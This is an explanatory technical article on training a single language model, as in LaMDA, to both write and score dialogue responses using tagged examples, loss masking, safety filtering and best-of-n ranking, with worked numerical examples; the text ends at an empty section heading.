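# Training one language model to generate responses and to score them, using tagged examples

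## Generators, discriminators and the need to choose among responses

A language model is a program that takes some words and estimates how likely each possible next word is. Chatbots use this ability to write responses. Developers can also train the same model to estimate whether a finished response has some property, such as making sense or being harmful. The model is called a generator when it writes responses and a discriminator when it assesses them. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) described a Google dialogue model that filled both roles with a single set of weights (the numbers adjusted during training). LaMDA wrote several responses to each message, scored them, and sent the user the one that ranked highest.

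### How a language model writes a response

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 32,000 in LaMDA's case. Given the text so far, the model assigns each token a probability of coming next. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it picks an end marker.

For example, a model might respond to the context "What's up?" with "not much". If it gives "not" a probability of 0.2 as the first token and "much" a probability of 0.8 after "not" (both numbers are invented), the probability of the whole response is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, ignoring the end marker.

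Training uses the same probabilities. At each step, the right answer is the token a person wrote next in the training text. The model's error, called the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Here the loss is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 for "not" and −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 for "much", or about 0.92 on average. The loss would be zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1. The training algorithm makes small changes to the weights to lower the average loss, and repeats this across the whole training text.

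Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. In the example it is 2.5, meaning that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) reported a perplexity of 10.2 for the best version of Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters (weights).

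Developers first train a language model on a large amount of general text, a stage called pre-training. LaMDA's pre-training data contained 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web pages. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. The loss can stay the same while the data change, so fine-tuning can teach a model anything that developers can write as text with a correct next token. Developers can write scores this way, which allows a model that generates responses to learn to score them too.

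### Why one sample is a gamble

The simplest way to pick a token is to take the most probable one every time. Chat systems more often sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, so that "not" would open the response in one conversation out of five. Developers can tilt the draw with a setting called temperature, T. The network gives each token i a raw score zᵢ, and the probability of drawing it is

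pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, T = 0.5 changes them to roughly 0.94 and 0.06, and T = 2 to roughly 0.67 and 0.33. Adiwardana and colleagues observed that high temperatures favour rare but apt words, such as names, at some risk of wrong ones, while low temperatures favour common words, which are safer but less specific. Another control, top-k sampling, limits the draw to the k most probable tokens. LaMDA and the final version of Meena both used k = 40.

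The risk from random sampling grows with the length of a response. If each token independently had a 2% chance of spoiling the response, for example with a wrong name, a contradiction or an insult, a response of twenty tokens would have about a one in three chance of containing at least one such token (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). Real errors are not independent, and the dependence can make matters worse. Plain sampling never erases a token, so a mistake stays in the context and the rest of the response tends to build on it.

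If a model has a 30% chance of producing a good response to a message each time it is sampled, sixteen independent samples will include at least one good response 99.7% of the time. But the user gets only one response, and a system that picks at random from the sixteen will still return a good one only 30% of the time. The benefit of drawing more samples therefore depends on how the system chooses among them.

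### Meena's rule and its limits

Adiwardana and colleagues chose Meena's responses with a method they call sample-and-rank, which needed no extra training. The system draws N candidates independently and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest probability. They normally used N = 20 and a temperature of 0.88. To measure the effect, they had crowdworkers mark each response as sensible or not and as specific or not, then averaged the percentages of sensible and specific responses to get the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA). Drawing twenty candidates instead of one raised SSA by about ten points.

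Increasing the number of candidates from twenty to four hundred did not help further. Sensibleness fell, and specificity rose only slightly. This seems odd at first, since a larger pool should contain better responses and a sound selection rule should find them.

An example from Adiwardana and colleagues suggests that the likeliest responses can make poor conversation. They gave the same model the question "Why do you like the ocean?" and generated responses in two ways. Beam search is designed to find high-probability responses directly, by extending several partial responses at once and keeping the likeliest. Its top result was "Why don't you like the ocean?", and seven of its ten best were variants of "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." Random sampling produced candidates with far lower likelihoods. The best scored −12.98, against −1.70 for the best from beam search, on a logarithmic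 scale where closer to zero is likelier. Yet the sampled responses were much better conversation, including one about snorkelling and moving to Hawaii to study marine biology.

So sample-and-rank probably worked in part because twenty random draws seldom include the most likely responses. Four hundred draws come closer to them. This is an inference from two separate results, but it fits the fall in sensibleness, because "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean" is contradictory as well as dull.

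Likely responses tend to be dull because a short, generic reply such as "I don't know" fits almost any question. It follows questions of every kind in the training text, so the model gives it a fairly high probability. An informative answer is one of thousands that a person might have given, in one of many wordings, and the model spreads probability thinly over all of them. Informative answers also tend to be longer, and each added token multiplies the total probability by a number below one, though systems often correct for length.

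Adiwardana and colleagues showed that bland responses can be rated as sensible. They built GenericBot, a toy chatbot that replied "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. Crowdworkers marked 70% of its responses as sensible, compared with 62% for Microsoft's neural chatbot DialoGPT, but marked none of GenericBot's responses as specific.

Likely responses can also be harmful. Likelihood measures how closely a response resembles the training text, which includes abuse as well as good advice. After a hostile message, a hostile reply may well be the most likely one. Pre-trained models hardly became safer as they grew, which Thoppilan and colleagues attributed to next-token training reproducing the mix of safe and unsafe examples in the original text.

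Meena's developers added two filters to its likelihood ranking of responses. The first was a classifier that removed candidates that looked sensitive or toxic while the chatbot was running. They also used a commercial classifier to remove potentially offensive messages from the training data. The second filter was a hand-written rule that deleted any candidate that overlapped too heavily with an earlier turn. The basic version had repeated itself toward the end of about a third of conversations, and the rule raised SSA from 74% to 79%, compared with 86% for people.

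Likelihood did predict quality when comparing models. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020), which announced Meena, emphasized that versions with lower perplexity got higher SSA scores, with an R² of 0.93 across eight versions. A model that predicts human conversation better will write better responses on average, but its most likely response isn't necessarily its best.

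### What a discriminator is, and what it is not

A discriminator instead scores candidates on a named property. Given a context and a response, it returns a probability that the response has the property, for example P(sensible | context, response). The property may be weakly related to likelihood, or unrelated to it.

LaMDA scores candidate responses on four attributes: sensibleness, specificity, interestingness and safety. A response is sensible if it makes sense in context and doesn't contradict anything said earlier. It is specific if it relates to this conversation in particular. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would fit many other conversations. A response is interesting if it would probably catch someone's attention or make them curious, or if it is witty, insightful or surprising. It is unsafe if it violates any of a list of safety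 objectives, which cover violent content, hateful stereotypes and profanity, among other things. LaMDA's quality measure, SSI, is the average of sensibleness, specificity and interestingness.

The word "discriminator" has a better-known use, from which this one differs. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced a method for generating data such as images by training two networks against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into a sample. The discriminator D receives either a real item x from the training data or one of G's samples, and estimates the probability that it is real. The two have opposite aims:

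min over G, max over D, of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

D is trained to raise this quantity by telling real samples from generated ones, and G is trained to lower it by producing samples that D mistakes for real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared G to counterfeiters and D to the police.

LaMDA's discriminator is trained on people's ratings of responses, so it scores how good a response is in some respect, and a machine-written response can score as high as any other. LaMDA's training does not reward the generator for making the discriminator err. In the adversarial game, training ideally ends with a perfect generator, and D then outputs ½ for everything because nothing separates real items from generated ones. Such a discriminator would be useless for choosing among responses, whereas a chatbot that filters and ranks its candidates needs informative scores for every message.

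A milder form of the adversarial problem remains. A system that keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates favours both good responses and responses that the discriminator overrates, and the overrated ones matter more as the number of candidates grows. Meena's results with four hundred candidates suggest that a score that is usable at N = 20 may be less reliable at larger N.

### One model in both roles

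LaMDA appeared in January 2022 as a family of models, the largest with 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena. Before fine-tuning, it chose responses almost as Meena did, sampling sixteen candidates and ranking them by log-likelihood, adjusted for length. Thoppilan and colleagues then fine-tuned it on a mix of ordinary responses and responses followed by a tag and a rating, which gave them "a single model that can function as both a generator and a discriminator". According to Google's blog post about the model (Cheng and Thoppilan, 2022), the generator produces several candidates during a conversation, and the system drops those with low safety scores and responds with the remaining candidate that has the highest quality score. Human raters scored the fine-tuned model above the pre-trained one on both quality and safety.

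One advantage of using the same model to generate and score responses is that it saves computation. A separate discriminator of comparable ability would be a second large network to train and run, and it would have to process the whole conversation again. The model that has just written a response needs only a few more tokens to score it. However, it may miss its own mistakes, because it scores them with the same weights that produced them.

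Most developers of chat models instead trained a separate reward model, which gives each response a score that stands in for human preference, and used those scores to train the model that writes the responses. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described this pairing as typical of large-scale training, with the reward model frozen while the other model keeps improving, and proposed merging the two. Single-model designs have since become more common. *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives a model's score of its own answer from the probability of one token after the answer ends. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters, describes dropping the conventional reward model and having the model under training evaluate responses on tasks that simple rules cannot check.

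However, a model that is good at writing answers may not be good at scoring them. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to solve mathematics problems and found that the models' ability to check their own solutions did not improve as much.

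## How a tagged training example is built and trained on

Thoppilan and colleagues illustrate LaMDA's two kinds of fine-tuning example, one for writing responses and one for rating them, with the same short exchange. The example for writing is:

- "What's up? RESPONSE not much."

An example for rating repeats this text and adds a verdict:

- "What's up? RESPONSE not much. SENSIBLE 1"

Two further examples keep the same exchange but end in "INTERESTING 0" and "UNSAFE 0" instead.

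### The parts of a tagged example

A training text that ends in a verdict is a tagged example, and it has five parts.

| Part | Text in the example | What it does | Does the model learn to predict it here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | What's up? | Gives the conversation so far | No |
| Sentinel | RESPONSE | Marks where the response begins | No |
| Response | not much. | Is the text to rate | No |
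| Attribute tag | SENSIBLE | Names the property to rate | No |
| Rating token | 1 | Carries the verdict | Yes |

A 1 is good after SENSIBLE but bad after UNSAFE, so the system looks for responses with a high probability of 1 after SENSIBLE and a high probability of 0 after UNSAFE.

The word "sentinel" has a different meaning in T5, a Google language model from 2019. T5's training procedure removes stretches of text from a passage, puts a sentinel in each gap, and trains the model to supply the missing words. LaMDA's sentinel only separates the context from the response.

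### The two losses

Let c be the context, s the sentinel, r₁ to rₙ the tokens of the response, a the attribute tag and y the rating token. For an example that teaches writing, the loss is the negative log-probability of the response, summed over its tokens:

L(generate) = −Σₜ ln p(rₜ | c, s, r₁ … rₜ₋₁).

For a tagged example, it is the negative log-probability of the rating token alone:

L(discriminate) = −ln p(y | c, s, r₁ … rₙ, a).

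Suppose, as before, that the model gives "not" a probability of 0.2 and "much" a probability of 0.8. If we ignore the full stop and the end marker, the generation loss is 1.61 + 0.22 = 1.83. Suppose also that after SENSIBLE the model gives "1" a probability of 0.7, "0" a probability of 0.25, and all other tokens a combined 0.05. The human verdict was 1, so the discrimination loss is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36. If the verdict had been 0, the loss would have been −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39, and training would have changed the weights more.

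Both are the ordinary next-token loss, applied to different parts of the text. A single formula covers them:

L = −Σₜ mₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

where x₁, x₂ and so on are all the tokens of the example, and mₜ is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for tokens that don't. Setting some of the mₜ to zero is called loss masking. The model still reads a masked token and can use it to predict later ones. In a tagged example, training therefore changes how the network processes the response, but only in ways that help it predict the rating.

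Thoppilan and colleagues describe the examples for generating responses as a context followed by a response, with loss on the response only. Their illustration also contains the word RESPONSE, but they don't specify whether the model learns to write that word or the system always supplies it.

### Why an unsafe response must carry no loss

A discriminator must be trained on unsafe responses to learn to recognise them. Thoppilan and colleagues give examples of what LaMDA generated before safety fine-tuning. One is the response "Send them off to war!" to the question "How do we get rid of homeless people?" As a tagged example, this exchange would presumably end in UNSAFE 1.

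If every token in that example counted toward the loss, training would make the model more likely to give the same answer again. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the tag comes after the response, so nothing marks the sentence as one to avoid while the model is predicting "war". The rating at the end wouldn't correct this, because it only teaches the model what to write after the tag. It would also be a small part of the loss. For example, six response tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, would add 13.8 to the loss, while a rating token with a probability of 0.5 would add 0.69.

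LaMDA's training masks the response in every tagged example, whether the rating is good or bad. In *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024) masked only the wrong answers. They trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, to end each answer with one of two new tokens, meaning "confident" and "unconfident". To build the examples, they had the models answer questions, then added the "confident" token to right answers and the "unconfident" token to wrong ones. Because they kept the loss on the right answers, those examples trained the models both to answer and to rate.

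Chuang and colleagues also tried training without the mask, on one set of questions. They measured the accuracy of a system that passes low-confidence questions to a larger model, and masking improved that accuracy for both models they trained. The test doesn't show whether the gain came from better answers or better confidence scores.

The method assumes that a model can learn to recognise text without learning to write it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They continued the pre-training of OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on roughly 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. One version of the model learned to predict all of the text, while another read the same text with the loss masked on sentences that a classifier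 had flagged as toxic or possibly toxic. The masked version wrote less toxic text than the unmasked one. Its hidden states (its internal summaries of what it has read) were also better for telling toxic comments from harmless ones.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on facts about invented authors and masked the authors' names. The model then used a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary training, but fewer of its answers were fully correct (20.8%, compared with 28.2%). These results support the principle behind LaMDA's format, but the conditions were more favourable because Wang and colleagues' models learned from all the unmasked text, whereas a model learns from only one token of a tagged example.

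A stronger measure than masking is to penalise the model for giving an unwanted token a high probability p, by adding −ln(1 − p) to the loss for each one. When Wang and colleagues tried this, it kept toxic output low, as masking did, but the model was worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, with a perplexity of 17.9 compared with 17.1 for masking. Masking seems safer for a chatbot that needs to discuss sensitive subjects politely.

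Masking an unsafe response avoids training the model directly to write it, but the response may still become more likely. In LaMDA, for example, the rating loss changes weights that the generator also uses. Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, tested how well masking keeps a model from learning private information. They fine-tuned an OpenAI model on computer code that contained invented private values, such as account numbers, then gave it roughly the first three-quarters of each value and sampled 128 continuations. Without masking, they could approximately recover 66% of the values. When they masked the stretches of text that another model found most surprising, this fell to 2% at the strongest setting. Masking the same number of tokens at random left it between 66% and 80%. Even so, they caution that a model may still learn masked information through context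 or repeated exposure.

LaMDA's format also masks the attribute tag, so a tagged example never teaches the model to write SENSIBLE after a response. Without this masking, tags might appear in ordinary conversation. Masking can also affect how a model behaves after later training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compared two models trained on a text with a special marker throughout, which differed only in whether the loss was masked on the marker. After both were fine-tuned further on risky advice, the model trained with masking was markedly safer. The researchers consider the reason poorly understood, and their marker had a different purpose from LaMDA's tags.

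### Why a next-token predictor can classify

A language model can produce ratings with its existing output layer, because predicting a token is already a form of classification. At each position, the model condenses the text so far into a hidden state, a list of numbers h. The output layer stores a list of the same length, wᵢ, for each token i in the vocabulary. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products to get the token's raw score, zᵢ = wᵢ · h. The formula in the previous section, with T = 1, then turns the raw scores into probabilities.

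In ordinary text, this is a choice among about 32,000 classes. After an attribute tag, only two of them matter, "1" and "0". Their relative probability is

p(1) / (p(1) + p(0)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁ − w₀) · h)).

This is logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no classification, with w₁ − w₀ as its weights. In the example above, it gives 0.7/0.95 ≈ 0.74. Chuang and colleagues compute their confidence score this way from their two tokens. Thoppilan and colleagues use the probability of the desired rating without dividing by the sum. Skipping the division makes little difference once the model has learned that only "1" or "0" can follow a tag.

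Training on a rating works the same way as training on a word. If the correct token is "1", the model might give it a probability of 0.7, give "0" a probability of 0.25, and spread the remaining 0.05 over all other tokens. The update then raises the raw score of "1" in proportion to 0.3, the amount by which its probability falls short of 1, and lowers the raw score of every other token in proportion to that token's probability.

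The tag determines which attribute the model scores. Since the tag is part of the text, the hidden state after INTERESTING can differ from the one after SENSIBLE, even when the response is the same. The tokens "1" and "0" can therefore be used for every attribute. Developers can add another attribute with a new tag and new labelled examples, without changing the network's structure.

Tags can take a different form from LaMDA's. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) trained models to check solutions to reasoning problems by adding the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" after each solution. The question serves as the attribute tag, and the "Yes" or "No" that follows is the rating token. The loss applies to that token, and the score is the probability of "Yes".

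### Classifier heads

Developers more often build a discriminator by adding a classifier head, a small layer that turns the hidden state into a single score. The model's loss is then −ln q for a good response and −ln(1 − q) for a bad one, where q is the score converted to a probability.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used a network that predicts, after every token of a solution, whether the solution is correct. They kept this network separate from the generator because they wanted to train the generator only briefly and stop it from overfitting (fitting its training examples too closely). They thought combining the two should be possible in principle.

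Some models can score responses but cannot write them. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025), researchers replaced the output layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a two-layer head that returns a score for a solution to a mathematics problem. A model that gives its rating as a token keeps its output layer, so it can still write responses.

A head can also sit beside the output layer, and then developers can protect the generator completely. Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *IntroLM*, added an extra token to the end of the user's prompt and attached a classifier head to its hidden state. They froze the model's original weights and trained the head, together with small additional weights that act only at the extra token. If H holds the hidden states that enter a layer and W the layer's frozen weights, the layer computes

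HW + (HΔW) ⊙ M,

where ΔW holds the additional weights, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and M is 1 at the extra token and 0 everywhere else. The system hides the extra token from the generator when writing begins. The model therefore writes exactly as it did before, which LaMDA's shared fine-tuning can't promise.

IntroLM had an 8-billion-parameter model predict whether it would answer general questions correctly, and the predictions reached an AUROC of 89%. AUROC is the chance that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure, so guessing gives 50%. A separate classifier with 435 million parameters reached 76%. A head on the last token of the prompt, without IntroLM's extra token, reached 87%, so much of IntroLM's advantage came from the large model's existing hidden states. The extra token helped more on questions with long reference passages, where it raised AUROC from 81% to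 86%.

IntroLM gives its score before the model has written anything, which suits its purpose of deciding whether a small model should handle a prompt or pass it to a larger one. But the score depends only on the prompt, so sixteen candidate responses to the same message would all receive the same score. LaMDA has to choose among candidates, so its score has to come after the response.

### Asking without training

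Developers can also skip the training and ask a model whether a response is good. They can calculate the score the same way, by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after the question, but nobody has taught the model what counts as a good response or how its probabilities should relate to the verdict.

Chuang and colleagues compared the two approaches by measuring how many questions a small model must hand over to a 70-billion-parameter model for the whole system to match the larger model. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the 8-billion-parameter model had to hand over 39% when it used its trained confidence tokens, and all of them when it was prompted for "Yes" or "No" instead. Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the gap, because a fine-tuned model that used the probability of its answer as its confidence still had to hand over 90%. On school mathematics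 problems, the confidence tokens had a much smaller advantage over that fine-tuned model, at 65% against 70%.

Zhang and colleagues also found that their trained verifiers beat prompted models on reasoning tasks. But their largest gains came from verifiers that write out their reasoning before answering "Yes" or "No", so those results don't isolate the effect of training a rating token.

### Choosing tags and mixing examples

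Tags can be ordinary words or tokens reserved for the purpose. Ordinary words already have meaning from pre-training, which gives the model a head start in learning what a tag such as UNSAFE means. But users can type ordinary words too, and a message containing "UNSAFE 0" might distort the discriminator's score. A system can block reserved tokens in users' messages, but the model must learn their meaning from scratch. Chuang and colleagues start each new token at the average of the existing tokens' vectors and let training adjust it. LaMDA's tags look like ordinary words in capitals, but Thoppilan and colleagues don't specify whether they reserved tokens for them.

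Another choice is how many attributes to put in one example. LaMDA's format includes only one, so a response with three ratings appears in three examples. This takes more computation in training, but the model learns to predict each rating without seeing the others. In a text ending "SENSIBLE 0 INTERESTING 0", the model could predict the second rating from the first without considering the response. This shortcut would have worked on LaMDA's data whenever a response wasn't sensible, because Thoppilan and colleagues automatically recorded such responses as uninteresting. Separate examples also allow the system to score one attribute without first scoring the others.

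Developers must also decide how much weight to give each kind of example. Zhang and colleagues make the choice explicit:

L = L(verify) + λ L(generate),

where a larger λ puts more weight on writing solutions. The generation part contains only correct solutions, for the same reason that LaMDA masks unsafe responses. Chuang and colleagues instead adjust the share of wrong answers that they keep in the training data.

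Thoppilan and colleagues describe a mix of generative and discriminative tasks, but they don't give the proportions or weights in their account of fine-tuning. For this stage, their table of training settings lists only the hardware and time, which were 64 chips and 36 hours for the largest model. They first taught the model to predict ratings, then used its predictions to select 800,000 turns of dialogue from 2.5 million, and fine-tuned it to write responses like the selected ones. They don't specify whether tagged examples remained in the mix during that last step.

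The proportions of the two kinds of example matter because a response contributes many more tokens to the loss than a rating does. Suppose a batch has 100 responses to imitate, each twenty tokens long, and 100 tagged examples, each with a one-token rating. The responses contribute 2,000 tokens to the loss and the ratings contribute 100. If the training program averages over all tokens, the ratings make up less than 5% of the terms, and the model may be slow to learn to score. Averaging within each example first gives the two tasks equal weight.

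## Generating, scoring, filtering and ranking responses

After training, LaMDA uses the tagged format to choose each reply. The procedure that Thoppilan and colleagues describe has five steps:

1. The model processes the conversation so far and samples several candidates independently.
2. The system adds the tag UNSAFE to the end of each candidate and takes the model's probability that the next token is 0. This is the candidate's safety score.
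3. It drops every candidate whose safety score is below a threshold.
4. It adds SENSIBLE to the end of each remaining candidate instead and takes the probability of 1. It does the same with the tags for specificity and interestingness.
5. It combines these three probabilities into a quality score and sends the user the candidate with the highest one.

The quality score is

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

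so it can't exceed 5. Thoppilan and colleagues gave sensibleness triple weight because this worked well across their measures, but they don't report which other weights they tried. Sampling the candidates is the only random part of the procedure. The system looks up the probability of a rating without drawing one, so a given response to a given conversation always gets the same scores.

The figure of sixteen candidates applies to the pre-trained model. For the fine-tuned model, Thoppilan and colleagues don't give the number of candidates, the safety threshold, or what the system does when every candidate falls below it. All candidates could often fail in hostile conversations. If the system generated sixteen and each independently had a 10% chance of passing, all would fail for about 19% of messages (0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19), and the system would need a stock reply or another round of sampling.

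The complete LaMDA system also looks up factual claims with a search tool and can rewrite a response to match the results. Thoppilan and colleagues place this stage between filtering and ranking. A rewritten response is new text, so a careful system would score its safety again. Developers can also adjust the ranking by hand. Thoppilan and colleagues ranked responses containing YouTube links higher in a version of LaMDA that recommends music.

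### A worked example

Suppose the model has written four candidates with the scores below, which are invented, and the safety threshold is 0.90.

| Candidate | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Quality score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 3.10 | Passes |
| B | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 3.85 | Wins |
| C | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 4.60 | Dropped |
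| D | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 3.70 | Passes |

C has the highest quality score, but the filter removes it before the ranking. If safety were a fourth term in the sum, with a weight of 1, C would rank first with 5.20 to B's 4.82, because its quality would make up for a 40% chance of being unsafe. A filter prevents high quality from making up for a safety score below the threshold. However, it also ignores differences above the threshold, so it treats safety scores of 0.91 and 0.99 the same.

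B beats D only because sensibleness has triple weight. With equal weights, D would win, 2.30 to 2.05. D is the livelier response, but it has a 30% chance of not making sense. B scores higher when sensibleness has more than 2.25 times the weight of each other attribute.

The threshold affects the choice of response just as much. At 0.98, only A would remain, and judging by its scores, it is probably a bland reply such as "That's nice". At 0.60, C would pass and rank first. Thoppilan and colleagues suggest that different applications could use different thresholds, depending on their risks and benefits. Developers can change the threshold without retraining the model, because it applies only to the finished scores.

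Scores for separate attributes can also contradict each other. D scores higher on specificity (0.90) than on sensibleness (0.70). Under LaMDA's labelling rules, a response that isn't sensible can't count as specific, so a fully consistent discriminator would never score specificity higher than sensibleness. The procedure doesn't check for this. The same rules give sensibleness more influence than its weight suggests, since a response that makes no sense should score poorly on all three attributes.

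### What scoring costs

Using one model to both generate and score responses saves computation if the system keeps a key-value cache. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which it uses when it processes later tokens. They depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the system can store them in the cache and reuse them as the text grows. When the system adds a tag to a finished response, the model only has to process the tag, because the keys and values for the earlier text are already in the cache.

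Thoppilan and colleagues count two extra tokens per score, the tag and the desired rating. One token is enough if the tag is a single token, because the model outputs the probabilities of all possible ratings once it has processed the tag.

For example, suppose the conversation is 500 tokens long, and the model writes sixteen candidates of 20 tokens each. Generating them requires processing 500 + 16 × 20 = 820 tokens. The table compares the processing needed to score all sixteen on four attributes, assuming that a separate classifier returns all four scores at once.

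| Method | Tokens processed for scoring |
|---|---|
| Same model, reusing its cache | 16 × 4 = 64 |
| Separate classifier that caches the conversation | 500 + 16 × 20 = 820 |
| Separate classifier without a cache | 16 × 520 = 8,320 |

Self-scoring therefore adds about 8% to the tokens processed. A separate classifier of the same size would double the total even with its own cache, and multiply it by eleven without one. Self-scoring also adds little delay. The model writes a response one token at a time but can process all 64 tags in parallel, since none depends on another.

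A separate classifier could score responses with less computation than LaMDA, which has 137 billion parameters, if it were small enough. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens multiplied by the number of parameters. By that measure, a classifier that caches the conversation would need less computation than LaMDA's 64 tags if it had fewer than about 11 billion parameters. Without a cache, it would need fewer than about 1 billion. So using one model to both generate and score responses saves a lot of computation only if good scoring requires a large model.

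The cache also takes up memory. The largest LaMDA has 64 layers with 128 attention heads each, and in the standard design every head stores a key and a value for each token, each made up of 128 numbers. This comes to about 2.1 million numbers per token, or 4.2 megabytes at two bytes per number. The cache for the 820 tokens in the example would take up about 3.4 gigabytes if the candidates shared one copy of the conversation, or about 35 gigabytes if each had its own.

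Each tag should directly follow the response, as a separate branch from the same cached text. Chaining the tags, with the next one placed after "SENSIBLE 1", would produce a kind of text that never appeared in training.

A chain would also change what the later scores mean. Suppose a response has a 50% chance of being sensible and, if it is sensible, a 90% chance of being specific. Its probability of being specific is then 0.45. But a specificity score computed after "SENSIBLE 1" is conditioned on the response being sensible, so it should be near 0.90. Scoring each attribute in a separate branch avoids this. Once the system has chosen a response, it can discard the branches and keep that response's cache for the next turn, so no ratings enter the conversation.

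### Filtering training data with the same scores

LaMDA's developers also used the scores to select fine-tuning data for the generator. The model scored 2.5 million turns of public dialogue from the pre-training data, rather than its own responses. The developers kept the 800,000 turns (32%) that the model rated as safe, sensible, specific and interesting.

Filtering the training data improves the candidates themselves, whereas ranking can only choose among them. If the chance that each sample is good rose from 30% to 50%, the chance of finding a good response among four candidates would rise from 76% to 94%. To filter the data, the model has to read each turn in full and can't reuse a cache from generation, but developers need to do this only once.

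A wrong score during ranking spoils one reply, but consistent scoring errors in filtering the training data can do more lasting damage because they affect what the generator learns. If the discriminator overrates confident claims, the filtered data will contain too many of them, and the generator will learn to make more. The same discriminator may then overrate those claims when it ranks candidates. Starting from public dialogue limits this feedback because the model isn't trained on its own errors. Thoppilan and colleagues tested the filtered training data and the run-time selection together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

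### Why the winning score is too high

Even small errors in the discriminator's scores can make the top-scoring candidate look better than it is. Suppose sixteen candidates each have a true 0.80 chance of being sensible, and the discriminator's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. A randomly chosen candidate would score 0.80 on average, but the top one would score about 0.89, even though it is no better than the others. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

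When candidates do differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for a simple case. Let the score be the true quality X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed, with an average error of zero. If μ is the average quality, the expected quality of a response with score s is

E[X | s] = μ + (s − μ) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

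If quality and scoring error have equal variance, the top score overstates the gain from selection by a factor of two on average. With a variance of 1 for each, the highest of sixteen scores is on average 2.50 above the mean, but the true quality of that response is only 1.25 above it. This is still much better than picking at random, and a perfect discriminator would average 1.77 above the mean.

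Well-calibrated scores would already include this discount. If 90% of the responses that score 0.9 for a given message are good, then a winner with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being good. However, the scores have to be calibrated for each message separately. A discriminator that overrates responses to some messages and underrates responses to others can be calibrated on average and still score a particular winner too high or too low.

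### How far selection can shift the output

Drawing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score is known as best-of-n sampling. Researchers measure how much it changes a model's output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the selected responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made each one. Gao and colleagues give it as

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

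The formula follows from ranking all the responses the model could write by their scores. Let u be the share of the model's output that scores lower than a given response. For a random sample, u is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. A response wins if the other n − 1 candidates all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n candidates could be the winner, so selection multiplies the response's probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The average of ln u over winners is −1/n, so the average logarithm of the multiplier is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

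For n = 16, this gives 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). For n = 400, the number at which Meena's sensibleness fell, it gives 4.99 nats. By the same measure, keeping 800,000 of 2.5 million turns shifts a dataset by ln(2.5/0.8) ≈ 1.14 nats.

The derivation assumes that no two responses have the same score. Ties make the true divergence smaller, so in practice the formula is an upper bound. In the extreme case, where the model always writes the same response, the divergence is zero however many samples the system draws.

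The multiplier n × uⁿ⁻¹ can never exceed n, so selection can make a rare fault at most n times as common. If one response in a thousand has a flaw that the discriminator scores highly, best-of-16 will return a flawed response at most 1.6% of the time. With 400 candidates, the figure could reach 33%. But Gao and colleagues point out that a small divergence doesn't guarantee a small change in quality, because a slight, well-targeted change in a model's output can have large effects.

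### When more candidates make the output worse

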